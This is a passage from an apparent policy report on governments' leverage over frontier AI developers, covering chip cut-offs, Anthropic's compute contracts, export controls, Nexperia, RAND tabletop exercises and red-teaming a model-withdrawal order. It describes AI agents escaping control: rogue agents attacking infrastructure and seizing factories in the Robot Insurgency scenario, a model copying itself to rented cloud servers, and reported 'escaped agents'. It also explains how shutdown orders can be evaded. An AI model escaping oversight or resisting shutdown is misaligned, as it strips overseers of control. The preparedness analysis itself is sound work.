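Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected rival hubs to appear and the imbalances to shrink. Farrell and Newman, who criticise their work, accept that networks may change in the long term but think they resist change in the short to medium term. For a regulator, much of this disagreement is about how many years the short to medium term lasts, and chips provide some evidence on that.

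### How fast a chip cut-off works

Take two developers with equal computing capacity. One keeps buying chips, and its capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. A government cuts the other off from new chips but leaves it the ones it has. After *t* years,

capacity as a share of the rival's = 1 ÷ 2.5ᵗ.

| Time since the cut-off | Share of the rival's capacity |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% |
| 6 months | 63% |
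| 9 months | 50% |
| 1 year | 40% |
| 2 years | 16% |

The developer still has all its existing chips, so if the government wanted to stop a training run with six weeks left, the developer could finish it anyway. On the last day, it would still have 90 per cent of its rival's capacity. A threat to its chip supply would worry the developer much more if it were planning a model for 18 months later, when it would have only a quarter of its rival's capacity. Control over new chips therefore gives a government leverage over a developer's plans but very little over its current work.

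The calculation leaves out several things. Chips break, which would make the developer's position worse. Better methods would let the developer do more with the same chips, though its rival would probably learn them too. It could also stop serving some customers and use those chips for training. Most importantly, it could rent chips from other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-supplied developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Google and Meta own about a third of the total and use much of that for things like recommending videos and serving cloud customers. A ban on selling chips to a developer would therefore need to cover renting too.

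A cloud company can suspend an AI developer's account in minutes. Training runs save their progress regularly, so the developer would lose only hours of work, but it could not continue until it found other machines. If it had several suppliers and copies of its model elsewhere, it could move the most urgent work within days. To prevent this, the government would have to reach all the suppliers at about the same time. It is also unclear which American statute would let officials order a cloud company to drop an American customer.

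Cutting the power is just as fast in principle, but data centres have batteries and diesel generators that usually last a day or two without more fuel. Utilities also supply whole buildings, so a power cut might shut down a hospital's records stored in the same data centre as the model. Even a precise cloud cut-off would interrupt every business that had built the developer's model into its products. A chip ban does little of this immediate damage, so regulators can threaten it more easily, but the developer can also wait it out more easily.

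### What Anthropic's filings disclose

A company that sells shares in the United States has to describe its main dependencies to investors, so its prospectus is an easy source to use when mapping its supply chain. Anthropic's prospectus grew more informative with each amendment. The version of 2 November 2026 listed about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

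*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the terms under which Anthropic owes the three largest cloud companies minimum amounts, whether or not it uses the capacity. The table adds SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and rents out its data centres. The table's last column uses Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of each commitment's yearly value with the supplier's revenue.

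| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How it can end | Share of supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall | 4.1% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach by Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | Anthropic can leave after a breach, or drop undelivered capacity | 2.1% |
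| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 | 63% |

The SpaceX contracts are the most interesting for a government looking for leverage. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), described a price of $1.25 billion a month and a right for either side to leave on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. By October the companies had changed the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found that the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and that neither side could give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. An official who mapped the relationship in June would have had the wrong price and exit date by the autumn.

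Anthropic may depend heavily on SpaceX for compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion on short-term deals with a seller it does not name. SpaceX earned $5.0 billion that quarter from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If the two sums are the same money, SpaceX received about half of Anthropic's compute spending. Its share of the capacity would be smaller, because short-term compute costs significantly more. If it cost twice as much per unit as the rest, SpaceX would have supplied about a third of the capacity.

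SpaceX also depends on the US government, which buys its launches and licenses its rockets. Officials who wanted to put pressure on Anthropic might therefore not need any power over it, because they could press SpaceX to use an exit clause already in the contract. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through xAI, so it might not need much persuading, but it would lose its largest customer. Officials would also face a legal risk. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone for their speech. After the San Francisco ruling on the supply-chain-risk designation, Anthropic would cite the 2024 case.

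Such a threat would be well timed for part of 2027. SpaceX's capacity could be gone by early April under the first agreement and by the end of May under the second. Some of the capacity that might replace it will come later, because about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier's financing, buildings or regulatory approvals, or can already be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop SpaceX first as cheaper long-term capacity arrives, so the threat would weaken as new data centres opened.

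Those conditions are a source of leverage. A county that refuses a building permit, or a regulator that delays a grid connection, can hold up a data centre that Anthropic is counting on. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda does not secure a lease on its site. But holding up a data centre affects what Anthropic can run in 2028, so it is no use in an emergency.

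Lenders could also hold up construction. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. In October, Musk wrote that debt markets had almost closed to companies that earned money only from AI data centres. His own company sells compute and has other income, so he has an interest in making such competitors look weak. But Anthropic also warned investors in November that some suppliers might fail to raise the money they needed.

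Amazon would be a poor way for a government to put pressure on Anthropic. It holds Anthropic notes and shares that it values at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it, so cutting Anthropic off would damage its own investment. Amazon also couldn't instruct Anthropic as a shareholder, because its shares carry no vote. The prospectus caps its holding at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent.

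A government could also attack Anthropic's income and leave it with the bills. Usage fees from business customers, many of them free to leave, made up about 80 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026, as Kahn reports. Anthropic has time, however, because it could add $14.8 billion of borrowing to its $131.9 billion in reserves. With $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year from October 2026,

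$146.7 billion ÷ $70.7 billion a year = about 2.1 years.

It could pay its compute bills at that rate for two years without selling anything, if it had no other costs. Salaries and rising commitments would shorten that period, but a scare lasting a few weeks would not bankrupt it.

Prospectuses have gaps beyond the missing Akamai contract. In their filings, Alphabet, Google's parent, calls Anthropic "a private company", and Broadcom calls it "our customer". Anthropic's link to the cloud company CoreWeave appears only in CoreWeave's press releases and an investor presentation, not in either company's regulatory filings. DeepSeek publishes nothing comparable to a prospectus. Officials who need a complete list will have to ask the developers and their suppliers directly.

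### How long a chokepoint lasts

American controls on chip exports to China are the best evidence on supply-chain chokepoints, because they have been in place since October 2022. Nvidia soon designed slightly weaker chips that the first rules allowed, and Washington banned those a year later. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a still weaker chip for the Chinese market, then let sales resume that summer. Beijing responded by discouraging its companies from buying the H20, as it tried to reduce China's dependence on American chips. The United States later loosened its controls further by deciding to allow sales of the much better H200.

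Smuggling weakened the controls further. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) puts the number of Nvidia chips Anthropic rented in its first SpaceX deal at roughly 220,000. The middle estimate for a year's smuggling is less than two-thirds of that, which could keep a few Chinese laboratories working but could not supply an industry.

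Chinese manufacturers have made slow progress. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By September 2026, four years after the first controls, DeepSeek was planning a major order of Huawei chips for a new data centre, according to a briefing carried on The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. The briefing warned that component shortages could limit Huawei's output and delay delivery.

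Export controls on lithography machines have lasted longest. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. A Chinese team had reportedly built a prototype by early 2025, but the prototype had not produced a working chip by the end of that year. A regulator mapping the supply chain might therefore estimate that a ban on one chip design would work for about a year before the seller or the buyer found a way round it, a ban on all advanced chips for perhaps five to ten years, and a ban on EUV machines for somewhat longer. These are guesses from a single case, whose target was a large state with money and engineers. An American developer has no comparable state behind it and could not easily hide a data centre full of smuggled chips, so controls on its supply would probably last longer.

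### Nexperia and the cheapest parts

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors. Many cost a few cents, and a car contains hundreds of them. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics ministry took the power to block important decisions at the company because it feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. It relied on a 1952 law that no government had used this way before. An Amsterdam court separately restricted Wingtech's control.

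The ministry had authority over Nexperia's head office, but China could block exports from the last stage of production. Nexperia made silicon wafers in Europe and sent most of them to Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting and packaging. In Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, the head of Nexperia's Chinese business says about 70 per cent of shipments came from the Dongguan plant. In early October Beijing banned exports of the finished chips. Within weeks Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and other carmakers were searching for parts.

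In November, China began to grant exemptions and the Dutch ministry suspended its order, but the court's restrictions remained. By then, Nexperia's European side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, so the Chinese side looked for other suppliers and had resumed work by September 2026. Li (2026) reports in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* that Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants over what it calls a rival supply chain in China.

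Wingtech has also suffered, losing 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026, when its revenue fell by 94 per cent, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). Some of that fall probably reflects businesses Wingtech no longer controls, rather than lost production. In November the Amsterdam court imposed further restrictions, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia plan to ask investors whether they would buy a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

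Governments already knew of Nexperia. Britain made it sell a chip factory in Wales in 2022, and the United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in 2024. But both were worried about who owned the technology. To foresee the trouble of October 2025, an official also had to know where the chips were packaged and how long a carmaker would need to approve another supplier's part. Nexperia and the carmakers could have provided this information, but it is unclear whether the Dutch ministry had asked for it.

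Farrell and Newman's theory would not have identified Nexperia as a chokepoint either. It exempts ordinary goods that have many suppliers and don't need a shared network, and several companies make similar diodes. But carmakers test each part before they put it in a car, so they depended on Nexperia until they had tested a replacement, which took long enough to stop a factory.

Some cheap parts of AI hardware come almost entirely from one supplier. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company best known for seasonings, makes nearly all of the insulating film used in the packaging of advanced processors. The film accounts for a tiny part of a processor's price, so ranking suppliers by how much money they receive would put Ajinomoto near the bottom. Regulators would be more likely to notice it if they asked chipmakers which parts they buy from only one approved supplier.

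## Tabletop simulations of an AI crisis

Even with a good list of their powers and a good map of suppliers, officials would still have to choose between their options quickly and with incomplete information during a crisis. They can practise this in a tabletop exercise, where they play roles, discuss an invented crisis and decide how to respond. RAND, an American research organisation, has published results from well over a dozen such exercises on AI since 2025.

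### How the "Day After" format works

RAND researchers devised the "Day After" format in the 1990s for nuclear crises and cyberattacks. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for AI. Ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. Each player speaks for a department, such as State or the Treasury, but does not have to imitate the person who runs it. Nobody prepares. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume politics and technology are much as they are now.

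1. In turn 1, an expert briefs the players on the crisis, using invented intelligence reports and news. A facilitator, who plays the national security adviser, leads a discussion of what the government should aim for. The players weigh options that their imaginary staff have drafted, and they advise the president.
2. In turn 2, the story jumps ahead, usually for the worse. The players get a new briefing and advise the president again.
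3. The facilitator then asks the players what they now think of their first advice. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis began.
4. After the session, analysts go through the notes and draw up three lists: the questions on which the players' decisions depended, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the plans (RAND calls them playbooks) they wished someone had written.

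These lists set out work for the government to do before a real crisis. RAND expects crises to shape American policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person, more than laws passed in advance will. If RAND is right, a government gains a good deal by finding out early which questions its ministers will ask.

### Four runs of a robot insurgency

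Starting in spring 2025, RAND ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times in two months, with 50 players in all. In turn 1, an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. By turn 2, a week later, investigators have established that AI agents carried out the attack without human direction. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking control of factories, for no known purpose.

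All four groups discussed at length who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for opposite responses. If China had done it, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres.

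Every group also wanted to switch off only the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines were most at risk. The companies that make and run the machines would have to cooperate, and some are abroad. Some players proposed building physical shutdown switches into the machines. In two groups, other players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

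These discussions came closest to addressing leverage, but they concerned robot makers and utilities. Frontier developers came up mainly as a source of expertise the government would need, because they employ most of the people who understand advanced models. Smith and colleagues do not discuss which law would let the government order any company to shut something down. Participants in Crimson Contagion, the 2019 pandemic exercise, at least learned that they were unsure what the DPA allowed. A facilitator of an AI exercise could expose similar uncertainty by asking who would sign each order a player proposes, and under which statute.

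In turn 2, the players considered counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Many thought a good response might be nearly impossible by then.

### A virus and a race

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), part of a RAND series whose reports all share that main title, describes ten runs of a scenario called Viral Uplift, with 119 players. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons.

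A main question for the players was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. A government needs leverage over developers to restrict models, but focusing on misusers mostly takes police and intelligence work. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help however a virus originated and would not require any AI company's cooperation.

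A third scenario, Two Moonshots, was about the development of AGI itself. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who expected the first country to build AGI to gain a big advantage wanted more aggressive action, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Bypassing procedures could easily backfire in a confrontation with a developer. The Pentagon skipped required steps when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which contributed to its defeat in San Francisco.

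### Losing leverage in the second turn

The exercises most relevant to regulators' leverage took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of the cabinet. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 1 July 2026) reports the results.

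The scenario is about FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model. The players' government has publicly backed and funded its developer. In turn 1, criminals are using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the cabinet has to decide how to respond.

This cabinet has a lot of leverage in principle, because the developer takes public money and can still control who uses its model. But the players had no reliable way to assess the model's risks themselves, so they had to depend on what the developer told them. To act against the company, the government would also have to admit its own failure and damage a business it considered strategically important.

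Each problem makes the other worse. Suppose the developer tells ministers that a new filter will block nearly all malicious requests by Friday. Ministers who can't test the filter must either believe the company or shut down a national champion on a guess, and most would probably wait until Friday.

In turn 2, another developer releases an open-weight model that is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safeguards. Shamir and colleagues write that this release eliminates the leverage available in turn 1. The cabinet could still order FlowGPT's developer to check users' identities or close suspicious accounts, and the developer might well obey, but the criminals could download the other model and carry on. Restricting FlowGPT might also do harm if hospitals and banks were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

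The loss of leverage was scripted, so it is not evidence that this would happen in a real crisis. But a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, described in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), makes it plausible. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, a hacker from China used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. Anthropic could have closed the hacker's account, but that would not have prevented the theft.

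The second turn also makes delay in the first look more harmful. Players had no agreed threshold for when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing before responding. In this scenario, the government's power over FlowGPT was useful only until the rival model appeared, and a real cabinet might spend that period arguing over definitions. Officials could, without anyone's permission, set a threshold in advance, such as a number of hospitals or power companies disrupted in one week.

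Shamir and colleagues' clearest finding about leverage is that governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. They suggest using public funding and procurement to get more. A ministry could require a grant recipient to hand over records of misuse within a day of a serious attack. It should set this condition before it pays, while the company still needs the money. The method suits companies that rely on the state, like the developer of FlowGPT. It would work less well on Anthropic, which lost its federal business rather than accept the Pentagon's clause.

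A few months later the European Commission had the same problem with real documents, which OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their escaped agents. The exercise had therefore found a real weakness before a dispute exposed it. The remedy is less clear for the officials who took part, because the AI Act allows the Commission, but not national cabinets, to demand such documents.

The United States has a similar weakness. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) points out that the country's expertise is concentrated in a few companies, which share information voluntarily. Governments are trying to build expertise of their own. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, France was a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and Germany has since set up an institute. These institutes can also see national security information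 that developers can't, so a government has something to offer in return for a closer look at a model.

### Exercises with companies and finance ministries

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has invited AI companies to its exercises. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two, both about security incidents involving AI. Participants looked at what information companies and agencies could share with each other, how companies respond to an incident that develops in stages, and how government and industry might work together. In the second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook for cooperation.

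Testing a draft demands more than a general discussion because people have to follow written steps and notice where they get stuck. But the companies in CISA's exercises were partners, and none of CISA's stated aims concerns a company that refuses to share what it knows. The exercises could therefore improve cooperation without anyone learning about leverage.

On 18 May 2026, the G7 finance ministries also finished a joint simulation of a huge cyberattack on all seven member countries. According to the U.S. Treasury (2026), central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities joined them, and the simulation tested improvements identified in earlier exercises. The group now intends to hold such simulations more often.

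In October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced joint exercises on AI. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the exercises will test how the financial system copes with AI-driven cyberattacks, and that ministers and central bank governors agreed to them at a meeting in Bangkok. In the official communiqué, the ministers and governors said only that they had discussed how frontier models affect cyber risk and ways to prepare together. Radiocor's *G7* treated this as only partial confirmation of the plan. Officials had not set a date by 17 October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

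The G7 could use these exercises to look for leverage as well as practise coordination. Finance ministries and central banks do not regulate AI developers, but they supervise banks, which are valuable customers of those developers. A supervisor who tells banks to stop using a model until its developer has fixed a weakness might get the developer's attention faster than an AI regulator could. Since 2025 an EU law has also let financial supervisors inspect the technology suppliers that banks depend on most. Players could try to find out whether that law covers an AI developer whose model many banks use, and how long an inspection would take to arrange.

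### The developers' own rehearsals

Curi reported for the news site Axios in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately working through scenarios. They imagine a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and then a public and political revolt against their industry. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

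The evidence for these rehearsals is thin because Curi's account relies largely on unnamed insiders. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of possible scenarios but said it did not treat them as inevitable. It did not confirm that any of them dealt with politics. Anthropic declined to comment.

Governments have mostly rehearsed for the attack itself, while the companies are also preparing for the political argument that follows. The planning Curi describes focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives believe regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe.

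Talking to Congress before a crisis seems a sensible use of AI companies' time. In 2008 Congress gave the Treasury new powers within weeks of Lehman's collapse, and legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever draft is ready. One candidate is a bill requiring a kill switch on advanced AI systems. It has support from both parties and some of the industry, though experts doubt that anyone could switch off every AI system. If the companies have spent a year explaining to Congress which kind of switch is practical, they will probably influence the wording. A regulator that has only rehearsed the first week of the crisis may have no draft of its own.

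The companies' assumptions also show how much leverage they think Washington has. Their planners expect Democrats to move fast to shut AI down after the November elections and to run into serious difficulties. They assume that Congress may lack the necessary expertise, that slowing the construction of AI infrastructure could do a lot of harm because the economy relies on it, and that dangerous open-weight models are already available to anyone. RAND Europe's scenario made the last assumption too, although AI companies have an interest in believing that nobody can shut them down.

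When officials and AI companies rehearse separately, each side practises against an imagined opponent. Officials may conclude that a company will give in to a threat, while its executives conclude that the government will back down rather than accept the consequences. The practice could then leave both sides overconfident going into a confrontation. Hegseth misjudged Anthropic in much this way in February 2026, and Anthropic may have misjudged him too. A rehearsal can correct such mistakes only if someone plays the other side and tries to win, as in a red-team exercise.

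Rehearsals could also make a confrontation less damaging. A developer that has worked out how to withdraw a model from one group of users can obey a narrow order without cutting off everyone else. But neither side has much reason to share what it learned with the other. If a company reveals what it fears most, for example, the government will know what to threaten.

### Telling leverage from coordination

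A simple way to classify a finding is to ask whether the problem would remain if the developer did everything the government asked. If so, it is a problem of coordination; otherwise, it is one of leverage. Ministers' need for secure telephones in a cyberattack is a coordination problem, because they would need them even if every company were helping.

| Exercise | Coordination | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
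| Robot Insurgency | Identifying the attacker; secure communications; a private channel to China | No dependable way to get companies to shut down chosen machines |
| Viral Uplift | Biological surveillance and early warning | Unclear whether to restrict models or pursue the people misusing them |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France | Thresholds for a crisis; warnings to the public; sharing intelligence with allies | Dependence on the developer for information; the cost of acting against a national champion; public money as a way to obtain information |
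| CISA's two exercises | Sharing information and a common playbook | None among the stated aims |
| G7, May 2026 | Responding to an attack across borders | None reported |

Some entries belong partly in both columns. Robot makers might be willing to shut down infected machines but have no way to do it. The government would then need engineers more than legal powers. The Robot Insurgency scenario did not settle this, because no robot maker took part.

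The leverage column has few entries, mainly because few of these exercises were designed to identify leverage. The European sessions produced the most entries, probably because their script included a named developer with interests of its own. Even those sessions ended at the cabinet's decision, so players did not fully rehearse using any lever. In two hours, players can decide to restrict a model, but they don't have time to draft the order, serve it on the company and answer the lawyers.

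Some useful levers may lie outside government. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which draws partly on five RAND exercises, argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of advanced AI in time, and so examines what businesses and civil society could do. An exercise in which every participant plays a minister will tend to overlook these options, such as a large customer cancelling a contract.

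### How far to trust the results

The results depend heavily on who plays. Of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had one current or former government staff member, two senior analysts and nine junior ones. Junior analysts may reason well about an invented cyberattack, but they are less likely than officials to know what the Treasury would refuse to do. The European sessions are better evidence of how a cabinet would argue, because all the players were senior officials.

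None of the players Smith and colleagues list worked for an AI developer. Some organisers do invite the industry. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* comes from a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, whose roughly 30 participants included intelligence officials, researchers and representatives of AI companies. Company representatives can correct technical mistakes, but they are unlikely to explain, in front of officials who might issue a government order, how their employer would fight it. The workshop forbade participants to reveal who had said what, but that doesn't help much when the officials are in the room.

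Whoever writes a scenario also decides much of what players will find. The script of Robot Insurgency hid the attacker's identity, so naturally every group wanted to know it. But in the real incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed what their agents had done, and the difficult questions were about the law and the companies' documents. Similarly, the European officials might not have thought of public funding as leverage if the script had made FlowGPT's developer a foreign company that took no public money.

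Robot Insurgency deliberately emphasised loss of control over AI because RAND's researchers considered the potential harm very large. Several of the project's donors also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise. Still, a group more worried about fraud or unemployment would have written a different crisis and identified different missing capabilities.

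Repeated runs can correct for an unusual group of players, but not for the script, since all the groups get the same one. (RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so the four are not strictly comparable.) The main benefit of repetition is that later groups notice things that earlier ones missed. Two of the four groups discussed how the public would react. Only one pointed out that rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that the players were relying on to organise their response. Suppose each group has a one in four chance of noticing a problem like this. Then the chance that every group misses it is

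four runs: 0.75⁴ = 32%

ten runs: 0.75¹⁰ = 6%.

Four runs would therefore miss such a problem about a third of the time. The ten runs of Viral Uplift were much more likely to find one, and they took only about 240 hours of players' time in total.

Smith and colleagues at RAND say that games are useful for exploring a problem when nobody yet understands which factors matter or how they are connected. They think judging which policies are best would take many more runs. They also plan to change one thing at a time, such as by letting players identify an attacker quickly, to see how much it helps. Those tests would be more informative than collecting another wish list.

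The economist Thomas Schelling, who organised crisis games for American officials in the early 1960s, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. A game helps because other people bring their own ideas. This is a good argument for using exercises to find unknown levers, but it doesn't show that exercises can predict how a developer will respond.

The best evidence on whether role-playing can predict decisions comes from an experiment that Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, published in 2002. Green took six real conflicts, including a pay dispute between nurses and their employer, and asked people to forecast the decisions the parties had made. Experts in game theory were right 37 per cent of the time, and people who read the descriptions and used their judgement were right 28 per cent of the time. Others, mostly students, acted out the conflicts in the roles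 of the parties, and their decisions matched the real ones 64 per cent of the time.

Six conflicts is a small sample, and the forecasters chose from short lists of possible decisions, which a real crisis does not provide. But the difference is large, and a likely reason is that people find it easier to act out several rounds of action and reaction than to think them through in their heads. If so, the "Day After" exercises leave out what made Green's role-plays accurate, because all the players are on the government's side and the developer's behaviour comes from a script.

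Someone could repeat Green's experiment using the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. One group of students would get the Pentagon's position as it stood on 24 February 2026, another would get Anthropic's, and the two groups would negotiate until the deadline. The organiser would have to disguise the names well, since most students will have heard how the dispute ended.

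## Red-team exercises against the regulator's own plans

In a red-team exercise, a separate team plays the opponent and tries to defeat a plan or system. AI companies mostly use the term for testing a model with hostile prompts to find dangerous behaviour, such as help with building a weapon. A government can also red-team one of its own powers by drafting an order and asking a team playing the developer's lawyers, engineers and lobbyists to defeat it. Only this second kind of exercise tests a regulator's leverage, because even 1,000 hours of red-teaming a model would not show whether anyone could make its developer withdraw it.

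### An order to withdraw a model in 24 hours

In a hypothetical exercise, a regulator has the legal power to order the withdrawal of a model that poses a serious risk. Its officials, the blue team, draft an order with a 24-hour deadline. The red team, all from outside the regulator, consists of a litigator, two engineers and a lobbyist. A retired judge acts as umpire. The blue team serves the order at nine on a Monday morning.

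The exercise may expose problems in the regulator's plan before the red team does anything. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers today. They ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible for the response and what legal power could force a shutdown. The blue team might spend its first five hours just deciding who signs the shutdown order.

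The red team's litigator asks a court to suspend the order because the developer had no chance to respond first. This tests the regulator's legal authority. Two American courts disagreed on much the same point in Anthropic's case, so the blue team can't dismiss the argument. The umpire asks for evidence that the danger cannot wait a week. The blue team has a test report, but another agency wrote it and nobody has cleared it for use in court. The umpire can only guess how a judge would rule, but officials have found a real problem with the report that they can fix the next day.

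Meanwhile the red team claims that it has already obeyed. The order told the developer to withdraw the model from "the public", which the red team takes to exclude businesses that buy the model through cloud companies, so it closed only its chat service. The blue team meant to include those businesses, but it does not know how many there are and cannot check whether their access has stopped. The regulator therefore lacks information, staff and a well-drafted order. An engineer could have helped with the wording, and the regulator could ask developers before a crisis to list every way they supply a model.

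Next, the developer threatens to move abroad, which tests how much it depends on the country. It can't move its data centres by Tuesday, so the threat has little force against this order, though it might worry a finance minister who hopes for new data centres. A developer with no data centres there could stop serving the country. That would satisfy a regulator that wanted to protect its own citizens, but not one that wanted the model switched off everywhere. The blue team has to decide which goal it has, and may find that its members disagree.

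The lobbyist writes to the developer's customers and asks them to call their representatives. By the afternoon, a hospital group and the national tax office have complained to the minister. The regulator is learning what harm its order would do, and that some of it would fall on another branch of government. It could respond by drafting temporary exemptions or asking important users to keep a second supplier ready.

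The four replies also reinforce each other. If a court suspends the order for a week, the customers have a week to complain. An official who prepared an answer to each reply separately might therefore still lose.

The red team's success would not prove that a real developer would resist. Its members want to win the exercise, while a company also has a reputation to protect and may prefer to comply. For example, Anthropic took two models offline in June 2026 in response to a letter that its lawyers could have challenged.

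### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisers can also spoil a red-team exercise by not letting the red team win. In 2002, US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a three-week war game that combined computer simulations with live troops. It wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", its concept for winning wars quickly with superior information. Blue played the United States. Red, commanded by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played the forces of a fictional state in the Persian Gulf.

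Blue sent Red an ultimatum with a deadline. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack no matter what Red did, so he struck first with missiles, aircraft and boats. Red sent its most sensitive orders by courier because Blue was good at intercepting electronic messages. Public accounts usually say Blue lost 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The controllers then ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships, according to Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. Van Riper wrote that they had worked backwards from the smallest fleet with which Blue could continue.

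The controllers had reasons for restoring the fleet. Live troops were waiting to take part, and General Peter Pace argued that doing so would give the military 13 more days of experiment. A flaw in the simulation had also unfairly stopped some of Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when a retired naval officer recalculated the losses without any hits from those missiles, only one more ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, survived.

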